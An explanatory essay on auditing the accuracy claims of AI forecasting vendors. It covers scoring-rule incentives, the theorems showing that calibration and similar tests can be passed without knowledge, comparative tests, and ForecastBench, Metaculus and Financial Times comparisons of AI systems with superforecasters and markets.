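A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about their expected score. Many care more about coming first. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and knows the other will report 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95%, they win if it does happen, which they think has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens their expected Brier score by (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225 but quadruples their chance of winning.

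Some contestants do play this way. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science website Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. A vendor that can advertise first place on a public leaderboard has the same incentive, particularly if it is allowed to enter several versions of its system.

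Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks one winner by a deterministic rule can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. They propose holding a lottery on each question, with better odds for forecasters who score better, and awarding the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Few vendors would want their ranking to depend on a lottery, so an auditor will usually have to work with ordinary leaderboards. On those, the gap between two vendors' average scores is better evidence than their positions.

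### Calibration without knowledge

Good calibration is weak proof of expertise, though vendors often present it as strong evidence. *Calibeating* gives a simple example. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

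A calibration test can even put forecasters in the wrong order. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, describe a place where each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. They give ten days of forecasts from three forecasters:

- The first reports the true chances, 80% or 20%, and passes the calibration test.
- The second deliberately blurs them into 60% and 40%, and also passes.
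- The third exaggerates them to 100% and 0%, and fails.

The Brier scores for those ten days are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.20, so the forecaster who failed did better than the one who blurred the truth. Jain and Perchet are interested in experts who could gain from blurring, such as an analyst who earns commission on certain investments. A vendor could likewise keep its sharpest forecasts for clients who pay more and show everyone else an excellent calibration chart.

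A forecaster who knows nothing can also be calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that the paper appeared seven years after the technical report.

An easier test shows how this is possible. Suppose an auditor checks only that the vendor's average forecast for Country A matches the share of months with unrest. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a strategy that passes without any knowledge of the country. Each month, the vendor adds up its past forecasts and subtracts the number of months with unrest so far. It then forecasts 50% if the result is zero, 100% if it is negative and 0% if it is positive.

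Suppose a vendor forecasts a 50% chance of unrest in the first month, then repeats the previous month's outcome, forecasting 100% after a month with unrest and 0% after a month without it. The running total of forecasts minus outcomes is plus or minus one half after the first month and never gets further from zero. After 100 months, the average forecast is therefore within half a percentage point of the actual frequency of unrest. But if unrest has an independent 10% chance each month, this strategy has a Brier score of about 0.18, twice that of always forecasting 10% (lower is better).

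It would also fail a full calibration test, because unrest would follow only about 10% of the "100%" forecasts. To pass that test whatever happens, the vendor has to choose its forecasts partly at random. Otherwise an opponent who controlled events could work out each forecast in advance, cause unrest whenever the forecast was below 50%, and prevent it the rest of the time. Nobody controls real unrest this way, but a strategy that works against such an opponent will work in any real country.

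Hart proves that such a strategy exists by treating forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who decides the weather:

1. Suppose the forecaster knows how the rainmaker decides, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of a limited number of values. Over many days, the frequencies will come close to the forecasts.
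2. So for every strategy the rainmaker might use, the forecaster has a reply that is well calibrated.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to games with two players, a finite number of options and random choices. If one player has a good enough reply to each strategy of the other, that player also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them.
4. The forecaster therefore has one strategy that is calibrated against every rainmaker, and can use it without knowing which one they face.

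The third step is surprising because having a good reply to each strategy does not normally mean that a single reply works against all of them. The theorem holds because the players can choose among their options at random.

Hart also shows that after N³ forecasts, the forecaster can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, where the error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points takes 1,000 forecasts, and five points takes 8,000. The forecaster must also see each outcome before making the next forecast. With monthly forecasts about one country, 1,000 forecasts would take 83 years, so the invented vendor is unlikely to fool anyone this way. It could much more easily look up the base rate and forecast 10% everywhere.

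### Can a better test keep out the ignorant?

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that auditors cannot screen out ignorant forecasters by replacing calibration with any of a very large class of cleverer tests. Call an expert informed if they know the true probability of each event as it comes up. Suppose a test passes every informed expert at least 95% of the time, however the world works. Then someone who knows only the test can also pass it about 95% of the time, whatever happens.

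The proof follows Hart's, with Nature in place of the rainmaker. Nature chooses the outcomes, and the vendor wins if it passes the test. If the vendor knew the odds Nature was using, it could report them and pass at least 95% of the time, because the auditor designed the test to pass informed experts. The vendor therefore has a good reply to any strategy Nature might use. By a version of the minimax theorem, it also has a single random strategy that works about as well against all of them.

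Sandroni's result covered tests that end on a fixed date. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to tests that have no end date and can fail the vendor at any time. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended it to practically every test of period-by-period forecasts, even one that uses an infinitely long record. His result holds for forecasts any finite number of periods ahead, so asking for forecasts three months ahead instead of one makes no difference.

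These results rest on conditions that an auditor can check:

- The test passes informed experts with high probability in every possible world.
- It uses only the forecasts that the vendor actually made and the outcomes that followed.
- The vendor knows the test, or at least the odds with which the auditor will choose between several tests.
- The vendor sees earlier outcomes before it makes later forecasts, and can choose at random.

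The proofs also don't show how to construct a strategy, only that one exists, as Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) point out in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*. Researchers have found simple strategies for calibration tests, but a dishonest vendor might have no practical way of finding one for a complicated test.

The first condition matters most, because a sensible test of skill does not meet it. Suppose the auditor requires a Brier score at least 10% better than the base rate's. If unrest occurs at random with a 10% chance in every country, an informed expert would forecast 10% every time and fail. An uninformed vendor could not guarantee a pass either, since nobody could beat the base rate except by luck. The test fails informed experts when they can add too little to the base rate to be of much use to a customer.

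The required margin is essential, because without it a vendor can pass with forecasts almost identical to the benchmark's. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a test that a vendor passes if its forecasts gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark's did, by any amount. For one country over 12 months, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences. The vendor can pick one at random, give it zero probability, and give every other sequence a slightly higher probability than the benchmark does. It then fails only if the sequence it picked occurs, so its chance of passing is at least 99.97%.

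An auditor can set the margin using the logarithmic score. If the vendor's total logarithmic score is lower than the benchmark's by d, the actual outcomes were eᵈ times as probable under the vendor's forecasts as under the benchmark's. If the benchmark is right, a vendor has at most a 5% chance of reaching a ratio of 20 to 1, whatever strategy it uses. Adding scores for many countries in the same month assumes the countries' outcomes are independent, which is doubtful when protests spread across borders.

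### Ways round the impossibility

Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, develops a test with a small risk of failing an informed expert. The tester starts with beliefs about how the world might work and also makes forecasts, updating them as outcomes arrive. To pass, an expert must assign the actual outcomes a higher probability than the tester did, and the expert's forecasts must keep differing enough from the tester's. An informed expert fails only if the tester quickly learns the true probabilities without help. Under the tester's beliefs, an uninformed expert has no chance of passing in the long run.

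The requirement to keep disagreeing with the base rate blocks a trick that could work in a real audit. A vendor could make bold forecasts until luck put it ahead of the base rate, then copy the base rate for the rest of the year to protect its lead. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the number of forecasts in advance and publishing, for each month, the score and how far the forecasts were from the base rate. If all the skill comes from February and the forecasts have matched the base rate since then, the score is weak evidence that the vendor can predict better than the base rate.

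Stewart's test works only if the tester's beliefs are broad enough. If the tester thought only two explanations of unrest were possible, and equally likely, the tester would soon learn from the outcomes which was right, and the test would then fail even an informed expert. A different test would not solve this, because if it reliably passed informed experts under both explanations, an uninformed vendor could pick one and pass about half the time.

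Testing a second forecaster alongside the first also helps. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one expert repeatedly puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% when another puts it at 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one of them will turn out to be wrong. An informed expert is certain to pass this test in the long run. An uninformed expert tested alongside an informed one fails in all but a "small" set of possible worlds. "Small" is meant in a topological sense, so the result doesn't provide the odds of catching a particular vendor.

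Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, also find that the presence of an informed expert reverses the impossibility result. Their test compares how probable each of two experts' forecasts made the actual outcomes. If one expert is informed, the test can identify which one to any desired degree of confidence within a fixed time. It may fail if the uninformed expert's forecasts happen to be close to the informed one's, an exception that Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) spell out in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*. In that case, a customer loses little by choosing the wrong expert.

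This is probably the most practical remedy for an auditor. Two vendors seal their answers to the same questions, and the auditor concentrates on the countries where they disagree. If one vendor said 40% and the other 10% for each of 60 country-months, the first expects 24 cases of unrest and the second six. The actual count will usually show which was closer.

A vendor can be closer to the truth than its rival and still forecast poorly. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. A comparison will favor the first, although both are wrong and anyone who said 50% would beat them. The auditor should therefore add a simple benchmark to the comparison.

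The auditor and the vendor can also agree on what kind of process produces the events. Suppose both accept that unrest in Country A is equally likely every month, regardless of what happened in other months. The auditor can then require the vendor to state that probability once, at the start, and compare it with how often unrest occurs over a long period. An uninformed vendor would have to guess. Pomatto works out which sets of assumptions make testing possible, and shows that whenever it is possible, the auditor can test the vendor by comparing its forecasts with those of an uninformed but open-minded forecaster who accepts the same assumptions.

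Some assumptions that sound strong are too weak to let a test screen out uninformed experts. Sandroni and Shmaya consider processes in which the order of outcomes carries no information, such as tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. Even then, with any finite amount of data, an uninformed expert can pass every test that reliably passes informed ones. An assumption can also be false, which can make a test fail an informed vendor. For example, unrest in one month often makes unrest in the next more likely, so a vendor that knew this would fail a test that assumes a constant monthly chance.

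*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) offers a version that is easier to put into a contract. It applies to theories that an expert can learn from data, such as the standard models in statistics. The expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. The invented vendor might promise that by 31 December it will name 20 countries in which unrest will occur in 35–45% of the following year's country-months. The vendor then has time to learn, but it cannot adjust its forecasts as the outcomes arrive.

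The last approach lets the auditor use more than the forecasts the vendor actually made. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) require the expert to hand over a complete theory before any data arrive, with a probability for every month after every possible history, including histories that never happen. Their test is guaranteed to pass an informed expert, and no random strategy is guaranteed to pass it.

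This would be impossible with human experts, because nobody can write down a forecast for every possible future. But a forecasting system is a program, so a vendor could give a frozen copy to a third party, who could run it on histories that did not occur. If the system searches the web, someone would also have to invent news reports from those histories. Even then, the guarantee is limited. Olszewski and Sandroni note that for any finite list of theories about how the world works, an uninformed expert can find a strategy that would very probably pass whichever theory on the list were true. In practice, an auditor would learn more by asking for a few conditional forecasts, such as the chance of unrest in August if the government raises fuel prices in July, and scoring those whose conditions are met.

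An auditor can also keep the test secret from the vendor. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy guarantees an uninformed expert even a small chance of passing every test that informed experts pass at least half the time. A vendor that prepares for a calibration check may therefore fail a check on how its forecasts perform in election months. But a vendor that fails a secret test will suspect that the auditor chose the test after seeing the results. To address this, the auditor can seal the extra checks before the first forecast and reveal them at the end of the year.

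## Choosing the comparison: base rates, market prices and human forecasters

The invented vendor's better system had a Brier score of 0.0675, a 25% improvement on forecasting the base rate of 10% for every country. But suppose unrest tends to last, so that of ten countries with serious unrest one month, six have it again the next, along with four of the other 90. Anyone who knows this can forecast 60% for the countries that had unrest last month and 4.4% for the rest. That rule scores 0.062, which is better than the vendor's system, and requires little more than last month's news. The vendor could still truthfully advertise a 25% improvement by choosing the base rate as its comparison.

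A comparison is fair only if both forecasters answer the same questions at the same time, because some questions are harder than others and later forecasts benefit from more news. The company Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, gives an example in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On 26 October, the prediction market Polymarket gave the Democrat Adam Hamilton a 38% chance of winning in Kansas. A week later it gave him 53%, and he won. A vendor that forecast 50% on 2 November would have scored better than the 26 October price but worse than that day's price.

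On 3,175 questions from prediction platforms, Dominus found that the market price had a Brier score of 0.0843 on one date and 0.0767 ten days later. A vendor that copied the later price and compared itself with the earlier one would appear 9% more accurate than the market.

Missing forecasts can also make a comparison unfair. Polymarket had no forecasts for the US central bank's meeting of 30 April and 1 May 2024, so Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* counts only the meetings and days that both sides covered.

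### From the base rate to the best forecasters

The table lists six comparisons, roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

| Comparison | For the invented vendor | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Country A's share of months with unrest in the past five years | The system knows more than the long-run average |
| Last value | Whether Country A had unrest last month | It can anticipate some changes |
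| Ordinary chatbot | The same question, put to a general chatbot with web search on the same day | The vendor has added something to the language model it uses |
| Crowd | The median forecast of volunteers on a site such as Metaculus | It does better than a free public forecast |
| Market price | The price of a bet on unrest in Country A, if there is one | It knows something that people betting money have missed |
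| Top human forecasters | The median forecast of a team of superforecasters | It could replace a slow and expensive service |

Harford quotes ForecastBench scores that show how far apart some of these comparisons are. On its index, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. General chatbots score a little over 61, members of the public 62.8, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9.

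Vendors have good reason to leave an ordinary chatbot out of the comparison, since it may beat their system. Metaculus runs contests for AI systems, which it calls bots, and enters simple ones of its own. Each searches the web, follows about 30 lines of instructions and averages five forecasts. In spring 2026 the best of these came 18th out of 173, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. It finished above 94 of the 111 bots from outside developers, though some of those may have lost ground by skipping questions, because the ranking uses total points. A year earlier, Metaculus' best simple bot had come second out of 96, so the leading developers now add more to the underlying model than they used to.

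Any given product may not keep that advantage for long. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems. A vendor whose system beat a chatbot last year should repeat the test against a current one.

Crowds and markets are harder to beat because they combine many people's information. Metaculus' community forecast has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

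A market with few traders can be less accurate than a good crowd, and top forecasters don't always beat a busy market. In the 16 Senate races that Good Judgment analysed, its superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on the day before the election, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). Alaska was still undecided, but the superforecasters would stay ahead whoever won it. Races held on the same night aren't independent tests, though. The superforecasters gave the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan better odds than the market did, and all three won, so one national swing may explain much of the lead.

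Most of the hypothetical vendor's 100 countries will have no market price or crowd forecast to compare against. The auditor can still calculate the base rate and look up the last value, and can ask a chatbot the same 100 questions on the day the vendor seals its list.

### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

ForecastBench is the main source of the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two other forecasting platforms. Each market question includes the price from ten days before forecasts are due.

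ForecastBench's human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in a single round on 21 July 2024. AI systems have answered new questions ever since, so the raw scores are not directly comparable, and ForecastBench adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions. It also gives market questions and dataset questions equal weight. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved, against 521 dataset questions, so half of the human score rests on 57 questions.

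In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as they were. For Cassi's system, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, so a gap in accuracy at least as large as the one observed would be common if the two were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

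A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equal, because a test with too few questions could not distinguish a superforecaster from a mediocre system. To support a claim of equality, a vendor should say in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the data rule out a gap that large. By that standard, a p-value of 0.14 is weak support for parity, and 0.41 is stronger support but not proof.

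The institute said that parity was "likely", that many confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and that the results fitted parity better than a win for AI. It also warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time".

Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI from a named team had done before. On a preliminary ranking using only dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events, while an AI system can answer many dataset questions by looking up figures and calculating base rates.

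### Good Judgment's reply

Eight days later, Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast*. Its objections deserve an answer, even though the company loses business if customers decide software is as good as its forecasters.

Its main criticism was that the institute had measured steadily improving machines against a human score fixed in July 2024. People's forecasting skill has probably not changed much since then, so the age of the forecasts is less of a problem than the change in questions. Dominus checked whether the mix of market questions had favoured either side. Forecasters in general do better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a group that got many such questions would have an advantage. But correcting for this improved the superforecasters' average score by only 0.0006. The dataset questions, which count for half of the total, still need a similar check.

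Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams outperform individuals. Taking the median of 39 people's forecasts provides some of the benefit of a team, because individual errors partly cancel out, but not what people learn from discussion. ForecastBench therefore supports a claim of parity with the median of superforecasters working separately. Good Judgment sells forecasts from a team that shares information and revises its predictions, and those forecasts may be better.

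Some market questions are also less demanding than the name suggests. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients, by contrast, want help with new geopolitical situations where data are sparse. This mismatch matters less to a buyer of unrest forecasts, because the ACLED questions are closer to what that buyer needs.

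Superforecasters had made similar objections before AI caught up. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Several respondents thought an AI win would mean little, and one pointed out that, with so many entries, some entry would eventually pass the human score by luck. Luck could explain any single entry's win but is a less convincing explanation for strong results from three separate companies, although their systems may share data and make similar mistakes.

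The last objection was that the top systems might be copying market prices, a possibility Good Judgment said nobody had explored. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, a general model from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

### The score for copying the price

A high correlation between a system's forecasts and market prices is weak evidence that the system copied the prices. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will be close to the market on those questions. Even so, only nine of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.99.

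A more useful question is whether a system does better than it would by repeating the price. In August 2026 Dominus, a pseudonymous author, answered it using 423,396 forecasts and published the code, so readers can check the numbers without knowing who produced them. The calculation follows ForecastBench's own scoring rule for market questions:

1. Take the squared error of the market price on the day that forecasts were due, and average it over all the questions. In August 2026 the average was 0.0769.
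2. For each question a forecaster answered, subtract the market's squared error from the forecaster's, then average the differences. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 on questions where the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.
3. Add the overall average from step 1, which gives 0.0596 for the superforecasters.
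4. Take the square root, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100. The superforecasters get 75.6.

A program that copied the market price on the due date would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3. The price that ForecastBench supplies is ten days older, and its error is 0.0076 higher. Copying the supplied price gives an index of (1 − √0.0845) × 100 = 70.9, so any system with a lower index would have scored higher by copying it.

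Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than this. The superforecasters were 4.7 points above it and Cassi's system 5.7.

Dominus's count of 442 forecasters who did significantly worse than the market comes from a separate test of 527 entries, many of them not on the leaderboard. The count is corrected for the large number of tests, and by the same standard no entry did significantly better than the market. Dominus describes the market price as the one the forecasters were shown, but the tests used the more recent price from the due date. That price is a reasonable standard for systems that can search the web, though it is harder to beat. Against the older price, fewer entries might have done significantly worse, and the best would have had larger leads.

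Without the correction, two entries beat the market: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it ranked so high on many of the same questions.

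Supplying the market price helps weaker systems a lot. ForecastBench gives its own baseline models the same questions with and without the price. Without it, their median index was 51.5, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With it, they reached 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have got by copying the price. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

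Even if an auditor finds that a system relies on market prices, the system may still be useful. Flahavan reports in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that the AIA Forecaster system was less accurate than market prices, but that combining the two gave better forecasts than the prices alone. This is possible when the system and the market make different mistakes. Suppose the market gives two events probabilities of 60% and 90%, the system gives them 90% and 60%, and both events happen. The market and the system each have a Brier score of 0.085, but averaging their forecasts gives 75% for both events, which has a better score of 0.0625.

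For a customer who can already see the market price, the best test of what a vendor adds is whether a weighted average of the price and the vendor's forecast is more accurate than the price alone. The auditor chooses the weights before the outcomes are known, for example half for each.

### Why the human score fell

On 9 April 2026 the superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3. By 10 August it was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Their adjusted score was still −0.0173, because neither their forecasts nor the market's errors on those questions had changed.

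The superforecasters' index fell because the number added in step 3 rose. That number is the market's average error over all the questions resolved so far. It rose by 37%, from 0.0561 in April to 0.0769 in August, as ForecastBench added questions on which the market was less accurate. The index was (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 80.3 in April, and the same formula with 0.0769 gave 75.6 in August.

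A vendor could exploit this without saying anything false. In April, an index score of 76 was slightly worse than copying the market price on the due date, which would have scored 76.3. In August, it was almost four points better than copying. A vendor that set its August score beside the superforecasters' April score would be comparing scores on different scales. The auditor should ask for the adjusted score, or for both index scores from the same day.

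New human forecasts would settle more of the dispute than further adjustments to the old ones. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment fears that forecasts from another single round would also go out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

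### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus already runs contests with some of these features. In its FutureEval series, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site compete against a team of ten bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the contest worked between January and April 2026:

- Bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them, chosen largely at random.
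- Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared 99 could not help a bot into the team.
- The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts.
- Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

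For each question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b / p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the bots gave 50% and the professionals 60% to an event that occurred, the bots score −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals have a statistically significant lead? |
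|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. At −0.26, the figure is 99.7%. In its July 2026 reply to the institute, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' finding that the professionals led every contest "by a large margin". The spring results, which Metaculus published in September, no longer showed a large margin.

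These results are good evidence that the teams are now close. The 95% confidence interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, which excludes a gap near the size of those in 2025 but not a small lead for either side. For the summer, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, and the improvement since spring was also too small to distinguish from chance. These were live forecasts, whereas most earlier claims of parity rested on backtests, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

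That result is for a team of bots, however, and individual bots did worse. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four professionals did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Adding more bots to the team did not help, since a combination of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten reports that two people finished ahead of Preseen's AI in spring 2026. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won for the first time that summer. With so many entrants and so few questions, the winner needs luck as well as skill. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen. He had noted in August that AI systems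 held five of the top ten places, which is stronger evidence of AI skill than the win. The autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027.

### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the interest-rate decisions of the US Federal Reserve. According to *Not So Fast*, the newspaper ran the AI on past decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop the AI from using later information. The AI did as well as the market but no better.

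The AI had achieved this partly by using market prices. Before the April 2026 meeting, it explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tracker of futures prices as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong. A customer who already followed those prices would have gained little from it.

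The superforecasters did better than both the market and the AI in September 2025. They put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but this is weaker evidence than Good Judgment suggests. At 92%, the market's Brier score for that decision would be 0.0064, where 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who says 100% gets the worst possible score, 1, if the bank doesn't cut.

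The longer record is more impressive. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets on Federal Reserve decisions in 2024–2025. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so two years give only about 16 decisions, many of them easy to predict.

Together, these tests suggest that by late 2026 the best AI systems were about as good as the best people on short-term questions with plenty of public information. Good Judgment may still be right that a practised team has an advantage where markets go wrong, but the evidence covers only a few areas and comes mostly from the company itself.

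### What each result allows a vendor to say

| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi on ForecastBench, July 2026 | "Our system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the median of 39 superforecasters who answered other questions in 2024" | "Our system is better than superforecasters" |
| A place in Metaculus' team of ten bots | "We were part of a team that came close to ten professionals" | "Our bot matches professionals" |
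| First place in the Metaculus Cup | "We won a season of about fifty questions" | "We are the world's best forecaster" |
| The Financial Times test | "The system matched the market on past interest-rate decisions" | "The system knows something the market doesn't" |

Only a vendor whose system was tested can make the claims that the test supports. The invented vendor might write on its website that "AI now matches superforecasters", which is roughly true of a few systems but irrelevant to its own. Most of the entries Dominus tested were AI systems, and most did worse than the market price.

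A system that uses the same language model as a successful one may still forecast less well. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran two GPT-5.1 bots with the same instructions and news search, changing only how much reasoning the model did before answering. In a ranking of Metaculus' own bots, the one that reasoned more averaged 11.3 points per question and the other averaged 4.6.

The same company's results can vary between contests. Cassi led the AI entries on ForecastBench in July, but its bot did not make Metaculus' team of ten in spring. The bot came sixth when Metaculus counted all the questions, so the difference may be luck, but a buyer's impression of the company would still depend on which contest they saw.

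Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to others. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander's article and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The invented vendor's customers will often want conditional forecasts, and a good score on ordinary questions does not show that the vendor can provide them.

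On some subjects, matching the best human forecasters does not show much skill. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. An auditor who compared a vendor only with superforecasters on this subject could rate it highly for repeating their mistake.

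## Luck, selective reporting and claims of profit

A system can beat a fair baseline by luck, especially over only a few dozen questions. A vendor can also make many attempts and report only the best. An auditor therefore needs to know how many questions the system answered and how many other attempts the vendor made.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the invented vendor and a rival answer the same questions. For each question, the auditor subtracts the vendor's squared error from the rival's, so a positive difference means the vendor did better. The average difference is the vendor's advantage in Brier score. Luck can move this average further when the differences have a larger standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.15 / √n, which is the typical size of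 the error due to luck.

At the usual 5% level, an advantage is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A vendor whose true advantage was exactly that large would pass only half the time, because luck would push the measured figure below the line as often as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true advantage has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so the number of questions needed is:

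n = (2.8 × 0.15 / advantage)²

For a true advantage of 0.02, this gives about 440 questions. Half the advantage needs four times as many.

| True advantage in Brier score | Questions needed if the spread is 0.08 | Questions needed if the spread is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 130 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 1,760 |
| 0.005 | 2,010 | 7,060 |

The spread is smaller when the two forecasters are more similar. It is 0.14 between the invented vendor's better system and the 10% base rate. On 2,386 past questions, FutureSearch found that its own system was 0.005 better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and that the older Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.005 better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the lead over Opus 5 was significant. FutureSearch's system incorporates forecasts by Opus 5, so the two make many of the same errors, and the spread between them was probably below 0.08. The spread between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6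 Sol was probably above 0.1.

An auditor who has each system's average score but not its answers to individual questions cannot remove the errors the systems share when comparing them. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 334 questions, and their scores had standard errors of about 0.010 to 0.014. The best two, OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, scored 0.135 and 0.139, so their order could easily be luck.

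Many contests are much smaller. Over 50 questions, with a spread of 0.15, a vendor with a true advantage of 0.02 would finish ahead of its rival 83% of the time, but its lead would be statistically significant only about 15% of the time. Lu cites an estimate that a perfect forecaster would lose a 50-question tournament to a noisier one 24% of the time. The Metaculus Cup has about 50 questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, Preseen's bot finished third in the spring 2026 Cup but was 40th partway through the summer Cup.

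### When many questions depend on one event

The invented vendor's better system beats the base rate by 0.0225. If the spread is 0.14, an auditor would need about 290 independent forecasts to detect that difference, and the vendor makes that many in three months. But its forecasts are not independent. A jump in food prices can cause riots in a dozen countries at once, and a vendor that happened to rate those countries as risky gets a dozen successes from one piece of luck.

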